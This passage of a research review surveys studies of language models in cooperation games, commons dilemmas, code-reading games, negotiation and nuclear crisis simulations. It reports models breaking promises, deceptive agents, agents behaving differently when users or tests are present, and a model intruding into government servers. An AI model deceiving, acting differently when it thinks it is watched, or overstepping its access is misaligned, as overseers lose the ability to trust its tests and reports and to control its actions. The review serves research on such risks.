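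A group of such models looks cooperative, but the cooperation is fragile. Mixed groups often missed their target when one model stopped contributing in the last round, because the others had contributed exactly their share. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar rigidity in models that anyone can download. People changed their behaviour depending on whether they kept the same partner or met new ones, but most of the models did not, and several cooperated more than people do.

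Other recent models have done the opposite. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They told each model to maximise its own points. In games played once, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved on average:

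| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| **None** | 7% |
| **Changing partners, with a record of past behaviour** | 23–32% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% |
| **A mediator that can play on the models' behalf** | 70% |
| **Binding contracts** | 80% |

A contract moves payoffs between the players. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both show restraint and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a contract makes any defector pay the other player 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and the other with 2. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

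When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the most successful models, cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts rose to nearly 100 per cent. This is encouraging because it means selfish but capable agents can come to cooperate. But the experiment's software enforced the contracts, and rival powers have no such enforcer. Their situation is closer to repeated play, in which the models achieved a little over half of the possible gain, even though each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

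When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 play a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best if all cooperate, the models regularly failed to find or choose mutual restraint.

Copies of one model might cooperate more readily with each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models and reports that telling them how similar the other player is to them can lead them to cooperate. Rival powers using the same model might therefore find restraint easier, though each would also have to consider whether its system was cooperating to serve that power's interests or only because it was facing a copy of itself.

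### Does stronger reasoning help?

The widely cited *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In each experiment, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. The agents could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other at their own expense, or a group without such sanctions. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put any number into its group's common fund, which grew by 60 per cent and was then split equally among the group's members.

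Four ordinary models never free-rode (contributed five tokens or fewer). The best of them, Llama-3.3-70B, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in the original human experiment. By contrast, o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 5.4 and free-rode 69 per cent of the time. The cooperative models kept order mostly through rewards, whereas people mostly used punishment.

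The evidence that reasoning makes models less cooperative is weaker than it appears from these figures. Most of the results come from five runs each, and two of the reasoning models had only one run. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 and then 12.6, though the last figure comes from a single run in which 30 per cent of choices were free-riding.

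In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect in one-off games with or without reasoning. This is probably partly because they told the models to maximise their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal. Reasoning models may work out the selfish strategy on their own, while ordinary models adopt it when asked.

Reasoning can help when agents fail because they do not understand the consequences of their actions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation called GovSim, in which models share a resource such as a fishery and must leave enough for it to recover. Only a small fraction of the models managed this, and most failures occurred because the models could not think through the long-term effects of taking too much. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a harder version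 in which five agents could write rules for their fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. They wrote rules that would have saved the group, including rules that removed some members, but then voted them down. Longer reasoning reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

So reasoning seems to help cooperation when agents would cooperate if they saw the danger, and to hurt it when the danger is clear but each agent would prefer the others to make the sacrifice. Even this may be too simple, since *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate although they would have sacrificed nothing by doing so.

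### Reading a rival's program

The theory of program equilibrium suggests that agents could cooperate if each could read the other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do from its code. It gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. Programs that used random choices were harder to predict.

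Accuracy of 88 per cent is impressive but too low for a country to risk its security on. A power judging eight programs, with an independent 88 per cent chance of being right about each, would get all eight right only about 36 per cent of the time.

The researchers then had agents based on one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Some agents simply tried to maximise their payoff, some had instructions to do so without deception, and others had instructions to deceive when that would increase their payoff. In each of ten rounds, an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Over ten runs of each pairing, the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

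This suggests that openness can make deception less profitable. But all the agents used the same model, so the deceivers were no more capable than their targets. A power with a better model might write tricks that its rival's model would miss. The programs were also short enough for a model to read in full, whereas rival powers would want to know what the model that wrote the program would do next.

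Earlier attempts without language models were less successful. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing an opponent's code proved so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. Nobody has yet shown that the newer results hold when the two sides use different leading models and have strong reasons to hide something.

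### Bargaining for a client

Negotiation adds private aims and promises that nobody enforces. In the board game Diplomacy, players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, negotiate, and then move at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had language models play the game and found that they broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They more often kept promises to defend or stay neutral, perhaps because those were easier to keep. They were most likely to betray their neighbours, who are natural allies early in the game and competitors later.

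Good human players lie in Diplomacy too, so a model that breaks a promise may be serving its side well. Researchers can test loyalty more directly in business negotiations, where they can write down exactly what the client wants. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses 18 kinds of negotiation, with parties such as insurers, landlords and employers' recruiters. The agent knows the worst offer its client will accept and which documents need the client's consent. In 47 per cent of the situations, it also has a tempting fact that it must not mention. An agent could get a good price and still fail its client by revealing that fact.

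*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents negotiating for named users behaved differently when those users were present. If this is common, a government that tested its AI negotiator under close supervision would learn little about how it would act unsupervised with a rival's negotiator.

### Loyalty or the model's own habits?

Different models behaved differently in Payne's games, even in the same position. Two equally able and perfectly aligned systems serving the same principal in that position should act much alike. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the alliance crisis for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of all-out nuclear attack and finished the same crisis in 16 turns. Payne had each model play both countries, and the differences between models persisted whichever country they led.

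This may be partly because the prompts didn't specify the leaders' ultimate aims, so each model followed its own habits. Clearer instructions should reduce this effect, as they did in League and Dawson's game. But they may not remove it, since most of the models Huynh and colleagues tested still failed to adjust to the risk when told that only their own payoff mattered.

Some habits could directly harm a principal. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 could save 1,000 of its own civilians only by a strike that would kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Playing the United States, the model struck China 10 times out of 12. When only the countries' names were swapped, so that it played China, it never struck the United States in 12 attempts. If both countries relied on this model, only the United States would have a system willing to defend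 it. The test was informal and small. The bias was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5, so it varies even among one company's models.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice differed greatly by country. The eight models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. This could be bias or loyalty, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Results for the United States have varied between studies. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test of seven models on 400 scenarios, in which the models were most aggressive when playing the United States.

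### Games without consequences

Small changes in how researchers ask a question can affect the answer as much as the choice of model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same final decision in a fictional war and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than when they reasoned in English. Answers can also vary when the question stays the same. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the prompts, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Researchers who ask each question only once can therefore mistake random variation for a consistent tendency of the model.

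The models may also detect that they are playing a game. When Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, but all nine took part once the same decision became a move in an academic game. This suggests that some models act differently in what looks like a game than in what looks like real life. High rates of nuclear use in games may therefore exaggerate the danger. Tests could also understate it, if a model detects a safety test and behaves more carefully than usual. Real incidents, such as the OpenAI model's intrusion into Australian government servers, do not have this problem, but they do not let researchers change one condition at a time.

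No one dies in a simulation, so a model has nothing to fear from losing one. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis, and that models may not share it. Any such lack of fear might carry over into real use, because a model serving a government would still have no cities of its own to lose. But a loyal system would take into account its principal's fear of destruction, which none of these games reproduces.

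The simulated world can also add errors. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model decides the results of each move, it shapes both what the players attempt and what happens next. A crisis may escalate because of that model's rulings. Matlin therefore considers such games useful for exposing a model's failures, but not for showing that it is safe.

The experiments also leave out the people the systems would serve. In Payne's games the model was the head of state, and no one could overrule it or ask for another option. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to prepare the choices than to make them. Leaders might reject a reckless recommendation, but they might also come to see nuclear threats as normal if their adviser suggested one in every five to twelve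 crises, as the models did in Jensen and colleagues' study. To find out, researchers would have to put people through the same crisis with and without an AI adviser. Jensen and colleagues recommend experiments on how people and models decide together.
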